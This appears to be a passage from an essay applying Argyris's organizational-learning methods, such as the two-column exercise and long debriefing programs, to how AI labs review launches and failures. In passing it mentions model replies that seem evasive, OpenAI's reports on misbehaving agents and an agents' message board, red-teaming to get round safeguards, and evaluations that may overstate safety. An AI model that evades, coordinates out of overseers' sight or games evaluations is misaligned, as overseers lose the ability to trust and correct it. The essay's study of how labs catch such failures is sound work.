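OpenAI's testers voiced sincere doubts about the GPT-4o update before the company launched it, so appointing a devil's advocate would have added little. Managers needed a reason to give those doubts more weight than the scores.

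### Argyris's two-column method

Argyris tried to change how people deal with disagreement. In his two-column method, someone writes down a difficult conversation in the right-hand column of a page, and in the left-hand column what they thought or felt but did not say. A manager at an AI lab might write this about a talk with an engineer:

| What the manager thought | What the two of them said |
|---|---|
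| Not now. We launch on Thursday. | The manager asked, "How sure are you about this?" |
| She has no evidence, only a feeling. | The engineer answered, "Not very, but some of the replies seem evasive." |
| If I ask to see them, we could lose a week. | The manager said, "Thanks for telling me. Let's keep an eye on it." |

The manager would probably say that engineers should feel free to raise doubts, and the right-hand column seems to support this. But the left-hand column shows that the manager had decided to protect the launch date before hearing the evidence. The engineer can't challenge that decision because she doesn't know about it.

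A facilitator and the other participants then help the manager redesign the conversation. The manager might say, "I'm worried about Thursday, and that may be making me dismiss this too quickly. Could you show me the replies, and tell me what would justify a delay?" The manager and engineer might still decide to launch, but this conversation is closer to Argyris's Model II because the manager states the concern about the date and asks for evidence that could outweigh it.

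Caceres Auqui and Furlan describe how Argyris and Schön built longer programs around such exercises. They observed people at work to infer their theories-in-use and interviewed them about their espoused theories. They showed participants the results and asked for corrections, then used two-column cases to examine defensive routines. Finally, participants practiced new ways of acting until they became habits. The overview *Chris Argyris* adds that the researchers were supposed to derive predictions from their picture of the organization and revise it if the predictions failed.

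In *Knowledge for Action* (1993), Argyris described a program of this kind that had lasted more than five years at a consulting firm. He began with its directors, who owned the firm, because they could change how it was run. They examined their own conversations and learned to discuss conflicts they had avoided. Argyris then extended the work to other consultants.

This program tried directly to change assumptions and looked for those changes in recorded behavior, which makes it more relevant than the debriefing experiments. It is also much harder to assess, because Argyris designed the program, took part in it and judged the results, and he had no similar firm without the program for comparison. The directors had invited him and kept the work going for years, so they were probably unusually willing to change.

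### Time and authority

Caceres Auqui and Furlan conclude that attempts to produce double-loop learning seldom succeed. In the studies that relied mainly on observation, programs often took 18 to 24 months because people had to practice repeatedly. They also needed visible signs of progress to avoid losing faith, and leaders with enough power to act on the lessons.

Hardless and colleagues (2005) used role-play and discussion to help staff re-examine how they managed projects, but the program had very little effect on important areas of the organization's work. The researchers concluded that they should have included people in key positions. Witherspoon (2014) worked with leaders directly, coaching them to reflect on a problem, see it differently and change what they did. The review reports that this helped them rethink how they acted in key situations.

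Leaders can also undermine debriefings. Grande and Kolbe (2026), in *How team debriefings can transform anaesthesia culture*, list blame and domination of the discussion among the common pitfalls, and recommend training facilitators and paying explicit attention to hierarchy. The people with the power to change a goal therefore need to take part without making everyone else afraid to criticize it.

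### What AI labs do and what they lack

AI labs already publish reviews of some of their failures. OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update and the Hugging Face breach compared what it had expected with what happened, much as an after-action review does. The UK AI Security Institute went further and reconsidered its decision to give models internet access. But these reviews followed serious public failures, whereas the Israeli pilots debriefed after every flight. Labs have said much less about whether they review ordinary tests and successful launches, where a wrong assumption may cause no visible trouble for years.

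Labs also publish incident reports, as OpenAI has done for its misbehaving agents. These reports can help other labs fix the same fault. The hospital studies suggest that incident reports will rarely lead labs to change their assumptions unless somebody with authority looks for patterns across the reports.

The labs' closest equivalent to a devil's advocate is red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave or get around its safeguards. Red-teamers usually attack the model without questioning the decision to build it. Anthropic went somewhat further in January 2024, when Evan Hubinger announced a team there whose job was to find ways the company's own alignment methods and evaluations could fail. Its members can challenge the belief that a good score means a safe model, and they may well be sincere even though the company assigned them the role. Nemeth's results suggest that they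 will have more influence if their colleagues know they are sincere.

No leading lab has publicly described a long program like Argyris's. A lab could start smaller by adding two questions to its debriefings: what did we take this result to mean, and what result would have made us stop? Gasser and colleagues propose expiry dates for benchmarks, and a lab could ask these questions each time a benchmark expires.

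The people in the meeting would matter as much as the questions. If the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board had held a debriefing before the Hugging Face breach, it might have described the problem well without changing anything outside the team. Like the surgical teams, the OpenAI team would have needed a rule for passing what it learned to people who could act on it.

Labs would also have to keep the practice going while their products changed. If OpenAI had begun an 18-month program when it withdrew the GPT-4o update in April 2025, the program would have ended in October 2026, after the launches of GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The managers who approved those launches would have had to practice on real decisions, with a release date approaching.
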